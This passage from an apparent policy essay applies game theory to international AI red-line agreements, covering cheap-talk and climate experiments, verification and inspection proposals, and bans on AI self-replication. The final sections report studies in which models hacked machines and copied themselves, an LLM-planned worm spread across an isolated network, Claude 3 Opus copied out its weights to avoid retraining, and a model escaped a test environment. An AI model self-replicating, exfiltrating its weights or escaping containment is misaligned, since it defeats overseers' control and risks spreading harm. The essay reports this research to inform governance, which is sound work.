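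Experiments have partly supported both sides. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) tested 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester. Each person played ten rounds, each against a different opponent. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer, knowing that it did not bind them. The study used two games that differ only in what a player gets by crossing. In both, players who both comply get 1,000 points each, and a player who complies alone gets nothing.

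| | Crossing pays the same either way (T = P = 800) | A crosser wants the other to comply (T = 900, P = 700) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust needed | 80% | 87.5% |
| Joint compliance without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Joint compliance with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Joint compliance after both promised it | 137 of 148 times | 32 of 130 times |

Without messages, most players in both games settled on the safe choice. Messages largely overcame this in the first game but not in the second, where Aumann's objection applies. The second game also requires slightly more trust, but this alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

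Honest promises were not always enough either. In a third game, T was 700 and P was 900, so a player who intended to cross wanted the other player to cross too and had no reason to lie. Players usually kept their promises, but fewer than half of the messages promised compliance. Many players seem to have used the messages to secure the 900 from joint crossing instead of risking it for the 1,000 from joint compliance. Parties who find the present race tolerable may likewise not try for a better outcome.

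The number of players who can send messages can also matter. An earlier study, *Communication in coordination games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992), tested the game in which crossing pays 800 whatever the other player does. Charness reports that in this study both players complied 0 percent of the time without messages, 53 percent when one player could send a message, and 90 percent when both could.

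Charness tested Aumann's objection with students in Barcelona and got a much more hopeful result than Clark and colleagues. In each round, one player marked an intended choice on a slip of paper, and both players then chose. Each player earned 90 pesetas if both complied and 70 if both crossed. If only one crossed, that player earned 80 and the other earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version, so the trust threshold ran from 67 to 87.5 percent. Crossing alone paid more than joint crossing (T > P) in every version, so Aumann's argument implied that the slips were worthless.

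With the slips, both the sender and the receiver complied in 86 percent of all rounds, compared with 16 percent when nobody could send a message. After a promise to comply, each complied 94 percent of the time. The trust threshold made almost no difference to these results.

Charness also had the sender choose first and mark the slip afterwards, with both players aware of the order. Compliance after a promise fell to 52 percent, and the overall results were statistically indistinguishable from those without messages. Compliance varied widely between groups, from hardly ever to nearly every time. The results fit Farrell's reply to Aumann.

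Nobody has fully explained why the Manchester players broke most of their agreements and the Barcelona players kept theirs. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, that handwriting may be more convincing than a computer message, or that the two groups of students had different expectations of each other.

The result was clearer in Charness's prisoner's dilemma, where crossing alone paid 120 instead of 80 and joint compliance still paid 90. Senders promised to comply 79 percent of the time, but 90 percent of all choices were to cross. Talk can therefore help parties reach an equilibrium they both want, but it did almost nothing when each party gained by crossing.

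When a developer signs a red-line agreement may matter as much as the wording. A developer that signs before deciding whether to build a forbidden system resembles Charness's more successful senders, who sent their message before choosing, while one that signs after quietly beginning the work resembles those who chose first. Outsiders often can't tell the two apart, so signing before the forbidden systems are within reach should make the promise more credible.

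### Signals that a violator would not send

The political scientist Andrew Kydd has studied how states can prove that they are trustworthy. In his theory, a trustworthy state has assurance-game preferences, while an untrustworthy one would exploit a partner that complied. A state can show that it is trustworthy by sending a *costly signal*, a step that a trustworthy state is willing to take and an untrustworthy one is not. Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev's arms reductions gave Western governments evidence of Soviet intentions that declarations could not.

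Suppose that a rival will comply if it trusts a party and cross if it doesn't. Under the first section's payoffs, a signal that lowers every sender's payoff by the same amount can't show whether the sender is trustworthy. Winning the rival's trust raises a trustworthy party's payoff from P = 2 to R = 4, and it raises the payoff of a party with prisoner's-dilemma preferences from P = 2 to T = 4. Because both gain 2, both will send a signal that lowers their payoff by 1, and neither will send one that lowers it by 3.

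The signal works if sending it does more harm to a party that intends to cross the red line than to one that doesn't. Halting a large training run might set a trustworthy developer back by 1, because it loses some revenue, and set a developer that plans to race back by 3, because it also loses its lead. If halting also brings each of them a benefit of 2, the trustworthy developer would gain 1 overall and the other would lose 1, so only the trustworthy developer would halt. Letting inspectors into data centres works in the same way, because inspection is a nuisance to a developer with nothing to hide but a serious problem for one that is hiding something.

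Both kinds of party give up very little by signing a red line or issuing a statement like Trump and Xi's in November 2026 on keeping humans in charge of major military decisions. The agreement would be better evidence of signatories' intentions if it required them to admit inspectors or give up equipment useful mainly for crossing the line. But disarming to prove good faith may leave a state exposed, so even a trustworthy state may refuse to take a large step first. Smaller steps limit what it can lose at each stage.

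### Bright lines and hidden thresholds

Trustworthy parties also need to agree on what they are complying with. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not arranged a place. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. Each person could expect the other to think of it, even though it was no better than other meeting places.

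Schelling applied the same idea to limits in war. Enemies can keep to a limit of "no gas" without negotiating because everyone understands it the same way, but under a limit of "some gas", each side may have a different idea of how much is allowed, where and against whom.

By this standard, a rule that no AI system may copy itself without permission is a fairly bright line. The Beijing scientists' rule against systems that "substantially increase" someone's ability to design weapons is less bright, because the parties would have to agree on what counts as substantial. The Beijing list also differs from the Global Call's examples, which weakens both as focal points, since a focal point is useful only if everyone has the same one in mind.

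The experiment in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) illustrates both the power and the limits of a focal point. In it, 400 students in Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15, which represented a climate catastrophe. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

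When the students knew that the threshold was 150, eight of the ten groups avoided the catastrophe. The other two failed because a single student in each contributed far less than promised. Fifty-six percent of the students contributed 15 chips, which was an equal share and an obvious focal point. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, since all ten groups avoided the catastrophe when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20.

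But when the threshold itself could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, none of the 20 groups avoided the catastrophe. Students proposed higher targets than before but bought about half as many chips.

Uncertainty about the threshold weakens each student's incentive to contribute. If each of the other students has bought 15 chips and the threshold is exactly 150, a student's fifteenth chip costs €1 and saves that student €15 by preventing the catastrophe. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 1 percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the student, and the chip's ordinary benefit raises the total to €0.20, much less than the €1 it costs. Each student therefore does better by not buying the chip, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, although the group would still do best to buy 200 chips.

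By this calculation, the game should change when the range of possible thresholds is about 16 chips wide. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with 500 students, again in groups of ten.

| Threshold | Value of one more chip, which costs €1 | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Students who kept their pledge |
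|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.05 for the last chip needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None for certain, and one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

The students' behaviour changed sharply where the theory predicted, and so did their honesty, because those who had a reason to keep their pledges mostly kept them. Reducing the uncertainty helps only if what remains is small enough. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 50 would raise the value of one more chip only to €0.35, still far below its cost.

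In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett writes that when countries know the threshold, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". This may not hold for AI. Nobody knows exactly which capability or training run would lead to a loss of control, so a developer that goes slightly further adds only a little to the chance of disaster. Diplomats can agree on a clear red line, but the danger may begin before it or far beyond it. A party could then cross the agreed line without causing the catastrophe that was supposed to deter it.

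According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups in such experiments still cooperate more when they face a threshold of unknown location than when they face none. And some AI red lines concern a single act, such as releasing a system that can copy itself, rather than the sum of many small contributions. If that act alone could cause the disaster, the students' problem with the value of one more chip is less relevant.

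### How people behave in a race

The climate experiments gave players one decision. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports on a race in which players made many. People recruited online played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units.

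A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version. The final analysis covered 338 participants.

Fernández Domingos and Han had expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. A separate test of people's attitudes to risk did not predict how they played either. In further analysis, which they had not planned in advance, the researchers found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80 percent. Players who were behind also tended to take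 more risks than those who were ahead, although the evidence for this was weaker.

People with assurance-game preferences would be expected to behave this way, because they cross a red line when others do. But people also match each other's choices in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, so the pattern can't show which game the players thought they were playing. Leaving aside the prize and the risk, the payoffs within each round were those of deadlock. Each player earned 2 if both chose unsafe development and only 1 if both chose safe development.

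The risk was also private: unsafe players endangered only their own earnings, whereas a company that loses control of a dangerous AI system could harm its rivals and everyone else. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a shared danger leads people to hold back. A private risk should be the stronger deterrent, because players can avoid it completely by playing safe, while a company that respects a red line is still endangered by a rival that crosses it. If people match a rival's unsafe choices even when doing so endangers only themselves, a single visible violation of a red line, or a false report of one, could lead others to cross it.

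## Whether a crossing can be seen in time

A party falsely accused of crossing a red line could use inspections to prove that it had complied, which might stop others from crossing it in response. The other benefits of verification depend on which game the parties are playing.

### Information with and without a response

In an assurance game, information alone can sustain compliance. With the first section's payoffs, a party should comply only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will. Suppose it starts 50 percent confident, and inspectors then check the rival. They catch a violator with probability *d* and never accuse a compliant party. If they find nothing, the party's confidence rises to 1 / (2 − *d*), which exceeds two-thirds when *d* is above 50 percent. Inspectors who miss almost half of all violators could therefore give enough reassurance. In Katzke and Futerman's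 stricter example, where a state has to be more than 90 percent confident, they would have to catch about 89 percent of violators.

In a prisoner's dilemma, detecting a violation helps only if someone responds to it soon enough. With the first section's payoffs, a grim trigger works if the rival notices a crossing after one round and the chance of another round is at least 50 percent. If noticing takes two rounds, the chance has to be at least 71 percent, and if it takes five, 87 percent.

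In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) compare states that cannot check on each other to players in a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that verification can allow states to reach agreements they otherwise could not. In a true prisoner's dilemma, verification does this only if the states would act on what they found.

### A lead that nobody sees

Companies usually finish a model some time before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, in which two firms choose between racing and pacing. Each firm now releases its models after a fixed lag *L*. Its rival learns about them only on release, and only released models earn profits or create danger. Suppose that both firms have been pacing and one begins to race in secret:

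1. The rival keeps pacing for a period of *L*, because it still sees only models that the firm built before it began to race.
2. During that time, the firm advances at speed 1 and the rival at speed *g*, so the firm builds up a lead of *L*(1 − *g*).
3. When the first of the faster models comes out, the rival starts racing too.
4. Both firms now advance at top speed, so the rival never catches up, and the lead raises the first firm's profits until disaster strikes.

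Take the same figures as in the earlier example, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety threshold. Pacing is still worth 0.400 per unit of a firm's initial profit, and racing in secret is worth about:

0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4*L*)

This reaches 0.400 when *L* is about 0.61, so pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than that. The same calculation for other hazards gives:

| Hazard | Pacing | Racing, if the rival responds at once | Racing, if the rival never responds | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
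|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.526 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | No limit |

The unit of time is arbitrary, but the rows can be compared. At a hazard of 0.4, openness cannot sustain pacing, because a firm would rather race even if its rival joined in immediately. Between the two cutoffs, openness determines whether pacing can be sustained, and firms can tolerate a lag about seven times as long at 0.9 as at 0.6. At 1.2, a firm would lose by racing even if its rival never found out.

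Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag and every level of risk, although Fudenberg and Koh use a looser definition of equilibrium for this result than for their main model. Firms facing a hazard of 1.2 don't need to detect each other's racing quickly, but each still needs a reason to expect the other to pace.

Faster detection can even do harm. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, includes a case in which firms can never restart once they stop, learn of a rival's stop after a random delay, and fear that the rival is an irrational type that will never stop. In one example, each firm gives its rival only about an 8 percent chance of being rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, two rational firms can still stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, they race until disaster strikes, because each would rather keep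 going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Below 0.6, stopping becomes possible again, since a firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow soon. With the other figures unchanged, the problem arises only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 12 percent. This is a reason for caution about slow monitoring between rivals that deeply distrust each other, but a weak argument against monitoring in general.

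### Models that companies use internally

The lag *L* in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* represents the gap between the models a company has released and those it uses internally. As evidence of this gap, Fudenberg and Koh cite the May 2026 Frontier Risk Report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The report is a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies deploy internally. They also name METR as an example of an "embedded evaluator", an outsider who follows a company's internal research. Such an evaluator could tell rivals about a model before its release, which would shorten *L* without forcing the company to release anything sooner.

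The model probably understates the problem, because it treats an internal system as useless and harmless until release. A company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, so its hidden lead may grow faster than *L*(1 − *g*). An unreleased system could also escape its developers' control, and rivals who learned of it only on release would be too late to respond, however willing they were.

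Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for embedded evaluators in September 2026. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, replies that they would solve the problem inside a laboratory but not between strategic rivals. An American evaluator's assurance that an American company was complying might not persuade Beijing. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, writes that Beijing sees an evaluation system based on US companies' closed models as serving those companies' interests, while Washington finds little reassurance in a sincere safety pledge that no outsider can check.

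### What states can check

Harack and colleagues estimated in July 2025 which kinds of international agreement states could verify then, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. These are four of their examples:

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
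| Rules on computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A red line on how companies train or run large models is mostly a rule about computations in data centres. Harack and colleagues concluded that states couldn't yet verify compliance with such a rule in 2025, but that the main obstacles were time and political will. They made the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers could spread training across many small data centres, that better algorithms would quickly reduce the computing power needed, and that a treaty would have to cover even secret military uses.

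Without each other's help, states can already use satellite images and intelligence work to detect large investments in chips and power supply, and may find a facility that another state failed to declare. They can learn much less this way about what the chips are computing. To check that, Harack and colleagues look mainly to the hardware, because chips are physical and easier to control than data or algorithms. Some leading AI chips already have security features that could help. Adding new features would take years, and nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Separate devices, for example in a data centre's network equipment, might need only months of focused work, but nobody has shown that they would work at scale. Inspectors could also interview staff, which would be comparatively quick to arrange but too unreliable to support an agreement alone.

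### Inspection without exposing secrets

Governments and companies may object that the access an inspector needs to confirm compliance would also let the inspector steal a model or learn military secrets. Harack and colleagues consider this conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements.

Arms control offers a partial answer. *If you can't trust then verify*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. The inspectors did not have to study everything a factory made to establish that no banned missile was leaving it.

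Harack and colleagues propose a similar separation for AI. As a data centre operates, its hardware produces *cryptographic commitments*, short strings that reveal nothing about the code and data but later let the owner prove that it has not altered them. The owner then sends the code and data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both parties have built and guard. Tests run there on the real data, and the parties see only the result.

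The LessWrong post describes a draft proposal by Naci Cankaya, designed to work even if neither side trusts the other's chips. Every answer leaving a data centre travels as light through a glass splitter, which sends one copy to a computer belonging to the inspecting state. That computer may send out only a fingerprint of the answer. The inspecting state later picks fingerprints to audit. In a sealed room, its own computer and the data centre owner's both repeat the calculation, confirm that the answer matches the fingerprint, and check whether the treaty allowed it. Only a signed verdict leaves the room.

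The number of audits needed depends on how much cheating the inspecting state wants to rule out, not on the size of the data centre. If 1 percent of answers break the rules, the chance that 300 random audits all miss them is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. So 300 clean audits give 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of answers break the rules, and 10,000 lower that limit to 0.03 percent. *If you can't trust then verify* concludes that such auditing makes cheating "almost impossible to hide".

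That is true of cheating on a large scale. But if a data centre produces ten million answers a day, 0.03 percent is still 3,000 answers. Random audits are therefore better suited to a rule about what a data centre mostly does than to a prohibition that a single answer could break. Cankaya designed the method for models already answering questions. Auditing a training run the same way could require the whole data centre to repeat part of the run. The post suggests that newer training methods, which divide the work among separate groups of computers, might make audits easier, but calls this speculation. It also describes the whole scheme as an early proposal that needs much more work.

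### When quick detection makes an agreement stable

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study AI chips with an added processor that could prove what a chip has done and restrict what it will do. They also ask how quickly two states would have to detect violations for an agreement to last. In their model, the other state abandons the agreement as soon as it detects a violation, and both race. Joint compliance is worth 1 to each state, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. The model needs three other quantities:

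- W, the value of winning the race
- *q*, the chance that the race ends in catastrophe
- *u*, the chance that the state that crosses first would win

Crossing does not pay if:

W(1 − *q*)*u* < 1

Suppose that winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. The agreement is then stable if the first state to cross has less than a 74 percent chance of winning. Quick detection keeps this chance near 50 percent, so crossing is worth about 0.68. If slow detection raises the chance to 80 percent while the prize and the danger stay the same, crossing is worth 1.08, and the assurance game becomes one in which each state wants to cross while the other complies.

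If the danger is great enough, the speed of detection stops mattering, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Once *q* exceeds 1 − 1/W, which is one-third in this example, crossing doesn't pay even for a state that is certain to win. (Aarne and Petrie give this cutoff as 1/W, which agrees with their own condition only when W is 2.)

The result depends on the assumption that defeat is as bad as catastrophe. If the first state to cross has a 70 percent chance of winning, crossing is worth 0.95 and the agreement is stable. But with the same odds, crossing is worth 1.03 if the loser of a safe race would keep even 0.3. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer conquest by other humans to destruction by AI, which makes crossing more tempting.

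They also warn that an agreement based only on verification could collapse suddenly, because its members would still own large numbers of unrestricted chips and could turn them to forbidden work as soon as one side abandoned it. The resulting race could be faster and more dangerous than the one the agreement had prevented, though fear of such a race might help deter violations. Chips that enforce the rules directly would avoid a sudden race, but a state that found a way around the restrictions would gain a larger advantage, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted.

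Even a small violation could do lasting damage, since anyone who learned of one secret data centre would wonder how many others existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the violator could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust.

A state that is already ahead may not want to join an agreement. With an 80 percent chance of winning and the same prize of 1.5, it would prefer one only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17 percent. Below that, the other state would have to offer concessions that made joint compliance worth more to the leading state.

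### A pact without trust

Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow and former chair of the Financial Action Task Force's risk group, doubts that the United States and China will agree on privacy, censorship or military AI. But neither country benefits from losing control of its systems, so Wagman suggests that they agree in advance on signs that a dangerous capability is approaching. These could include AI doing much more AI research by itself, models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or unusual growth in computing power. If the signs appeared before safeguards were ready, both countries would pause specified kinds of development.

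Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims instead to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying is the rational choice. Being able to detect cheating would reassure a government with assurance-game preferences, and the consequences would deter one that wants to cross the red line. Braking early also leaves time for slow detection. If the signs appear a year before the dangerous capability and the other side takes six months to notice them, it still has six months to respond.

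Many of the proposed signs are visible only inside companies. A rival's satellites may detect a new data centre, but they can't show how much of a laboratory's research is done by AI. The pact would therefore depend on the kind of inspection that Harack and colleagues expected to take years to build. The two governments would also have to turn phrases like "unusual increases" into numbers. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments with uncertain thresholds suggest that doing so would be worth the effort.

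Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further and propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research now, instead of waiting for warning signs. They make verification central to the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. Dong agrees that verification can come before trust, as it did in the Cold War.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sets a more modest goal. It suggests that each country reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, while talks make each side more aware of the other's safety practices. This would work for precautions that are worth taking even if the rival takes none, as in a harmony game, but it would not persuade a government to give up an advantage that it would surrender only if its rival did too.

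Even reliable inspections show only what a party is doing now. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that a state might behave well only until AI made it dominant, because the gains from dominance could outweigh whatever it had given up to appear trustworthy. Another is that its leaders or their aims might change. Public promises may not help much, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the country.

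Patell and Guest still think partial reassurance could be useful. Rivals may doubt that AI can bring such dominance or that the United States is close to achieving it, so modest reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. Patell and Guest also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten rivals in this way even if it wanted to. A red line against building a dangerous system has a similar advantage over a promise not to misuse one, because inspectors can look for the system but can't inspect a future government's intentions.

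## Which game fits a ban on self-replication

A red line on self-replication can forbid developers to let an AI system copy itself without authorisation, or forbid them to build a system that is able to do so. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives an example of the first kind when it lists "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" among the things AI systems must not do. The IDAIS scientists in Beijing chose the second, writing that no system should "be able to" copy itself on its own. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* describes their proposal as a ban on developing such systems. The Global Call's example also covers systems "capable of" replicating.

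A developer gives up much more under the second draft than under the first, so each needs its own payoff table. In both tables below, joint compliance is worth 0, and the other payoffs show what a party gains or loses compared with that. They depend on three things:

- what a party gains by crossing, some of which may come from its rival
- the harm that one crossing does to each party, including the one that crosses
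- the extra harm if both cross, which is probably smaller, because software that is already spreading will have done much of the damage

### Banning the act

Developers earn no revenue from unauthorised copying, so a company that lets it happen gains only what it saves on prevention, such as securing its models and monitoring what they do. Suppose that saving is worth 1, one escaped system does 6 units of harm to each party, and a second does 2 more to each. A party's payoff is then 1 − 6 = −5 if it alone crosses the line, −6 if it alone complies, and 1 − 8 = −7 if both cross.

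| Ban on unauthorised copying | B complies | B crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 0, 0 | −6, −5 |
| **A crosses** | −5, −6 | −7, −7 |

Complying is best whatever the other party does, so this is a harmony game. If a second escape added no damage, joint crossing would be worth −5, and a party whose rival had already let a system loose would have no reason to keep taking precautions. That would make it an assurance game, but one that requires little trust, because a party should comply if it is more than 17 percent confident that the other will. Even with ten rivals, any of which could cause the whole harm alone, each would need only about an 84 percent chance of complying.

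The harm of 6 has to fall on the party that makes the decision. An outbreak could do enormous damage around the world while the company responsible faced only a few lawsuits. If the company expected the harm to itself to be less than 1, it would do better by neglecting its precautions. A government has more reason to care about damage to its whole economy, and it can make its companies care by holding them liable. The harmony game is therefore more plausible between governments than between companies.

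### Banning the ability

An AI agent has much of what it needs to copy itself if it can work on an unfamiliar computer, install software, correct its own mistakes and work for hours without help. Customers and governments pay for those skills. Suppose that a developer with such an agent earns 2 more from its customers, after paying for precautions, and takes another 2 from a rival that has complied. The precautions halve the expected harm to each developer, to 3 from the first crossing and 1 more from the second. Crossing alone is then worth 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and complying alone is worth −2 − 3 = −5. If both cross, neither takes customers from the other, and each gets 2 − 4 = −2.

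| Ban on building able systems | B complies | B crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| **A crosses** | 1, −5 | −2, −2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. How long it remains one depends on how much of the original harm gets past the precautions:

| Share of the harm that remains | Game |
|---|---|
| More than two-thirds | Assurance game |
| Between one-quarter and two-thirds | Prisoner's dilemma |
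| Less than one-quarter | Deadlock |

Developers who are very confident in their precautions are in deadlock, so they have no reason to want a ban on the ability to self-replicate. Better compliance with a ban on the act of self-replication therefore weakens support for a ban on the ability. But for someone who expects almost any system capable of self-replication to escape eventually, the ban on the ability is an assurance game.

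### What the tests have found

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports tests at Fudan University in Shanghai of two freely downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. The researchers told each model ten times to replicate itself on the computer where it was running, and counted a trial as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Meta's model succeeded five times and Alibaba's nine, and neither ever refused. OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of risk for their own stronger models. The group's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), points out that earlier evaluations had scored separate subtasks, whereas the Fudan tests covered the whole task.

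However, the task was fairly easy. The models didn't have to break into another machine, pay for computing power or avoid detection, and ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the harder parts separately with its RepliBench evaluations, which measure skills a system would need to spread across the internet, including obtaining money and computing power. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 percent by summer 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that models did worst at the later stages, when they had to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

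*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reports tests that combined hacking and copying. Each model had to break into a machine with a simple security flaw and leave a working AI system running there.

| Model | Released | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
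| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

A small downloadable model, Qwen3.6-27B, also reached 33 percent. In a separate run, it spread from one machine to three others in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the four machines were on three continents. Each copy attacked the next machine, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The researchers told the models where to find the target machines, which had none of the defences a company would normally use. Claude and GPT had no access to their own *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they installed a Qwen model instead of copying themselves.

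Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a *worm*, a program that spreads from one computer to the next, and had a language model plan its attacks. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines to which they had added common security weaknesses. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20 machines, or 62 percent of the network.

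The most recent warning came in October from Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which studied whether AI could spread through cheap household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. Small models could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. A more capable model, GLM-5.2, could do the whole task in simplified tests that left out some security steps, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The number of copies of such software might take days to double, but nobody could turn them all off from one central point.

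### Whether anyone has crossed the line

If the ban covers the ability to self-replicate, developers have already crossed the line. Models have broken into other machines, and their copies have gone on to do the same. One could still argue in 2024 that copying files on the same computer shouldn't count, but that argument is now much weaker. It is still uncertain whether any system could keep spreading against real defences. Segerie, one of the Global Call's organisers, accepted that replication was possible in principle but thought that current systems could not yet do it at full scale on the internet.

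Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", their weakest grade, because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results. But they considered only systems available up to mid-2025, before most of the improvement shown in Air and colleagues' table.

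None of these results violates a ban on the act, because the researchers told the systems to copy themselves and kept them in controlled settings. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Some models have tried under artificial pressure. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. They also cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes a model that escaped from a restricted test environment but did not copy itself.

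OpenAI and Anthropic both once treated replication as a reason for stronger safeguards. As Air and colleagues recount, Anthropic's October 2024 policy made it a "checkpoint" that no longer triggered those safeguards by itself, and the 2026 version removed it from the list of triggers. In 2025, OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up releases. The Fudan results can't explain Anthropic's first change, which came two months earlier, and either company may have decided that other abilities were better signs of danger. Still, both later released models that were much better at replication. That is what the second payoff table predicts, although the companies would behave the same way in a deadlock.

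ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic's advice in October was to make devices harder to attack and to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay". Nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A developer who now builds another system that can self-replicate would therefore add less harm than the first developer to cross that line, which makes a ban on the ability harder to sustain than it would have been in 2023.

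### States that want software to spread

The ban on the act looks weakest when a state wants self-spreading software. Air and colleagues suggest that state-aligned groups could use it to spy, evade sanctions or keep their access to a network while its owners try to remove them. A state that launched such software might not violate the Global Call's wording of the red line, because an official would have authorised the copying. The Beijing wording is stricter because it also requires human assistance.

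Suppose a ban did cover such operations, and the damage is the same as in the first table. If two states both want the software, their game depends on how much an operation is worth. It is a harmony game if that value is below 2, an assurance game between 2 and 6, a prisoner's dilemma between 6 and 8, and deadlock above 8.

These figures assume that a state suffers as much from its own worm as its target does. If the state could avoid nine-tenths of the damage, it would gain by crossing the red line alone whenever the operation was worth more than 0.6.

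The usual reply is that no state could confine the software, and Guan and colleagues' results give this some support. Their worm ran its own AI model on machines it had taken over, so removing any one machine did not stop it. It also exploited three weaknesses that became public only after the model was trained, so even its designers could not have listed every system it might attack.

NotPetya, a much simpler worm, caused more than $10 billion of damage worldwide in 2017. Western governments blamed the Russian military, but the worm also hit Russian companies, which shows how hard it is to confine a worm to its targets. Still, most of the damage fell on other countries, and a state might accept some losses at home for an operation it valued highly.

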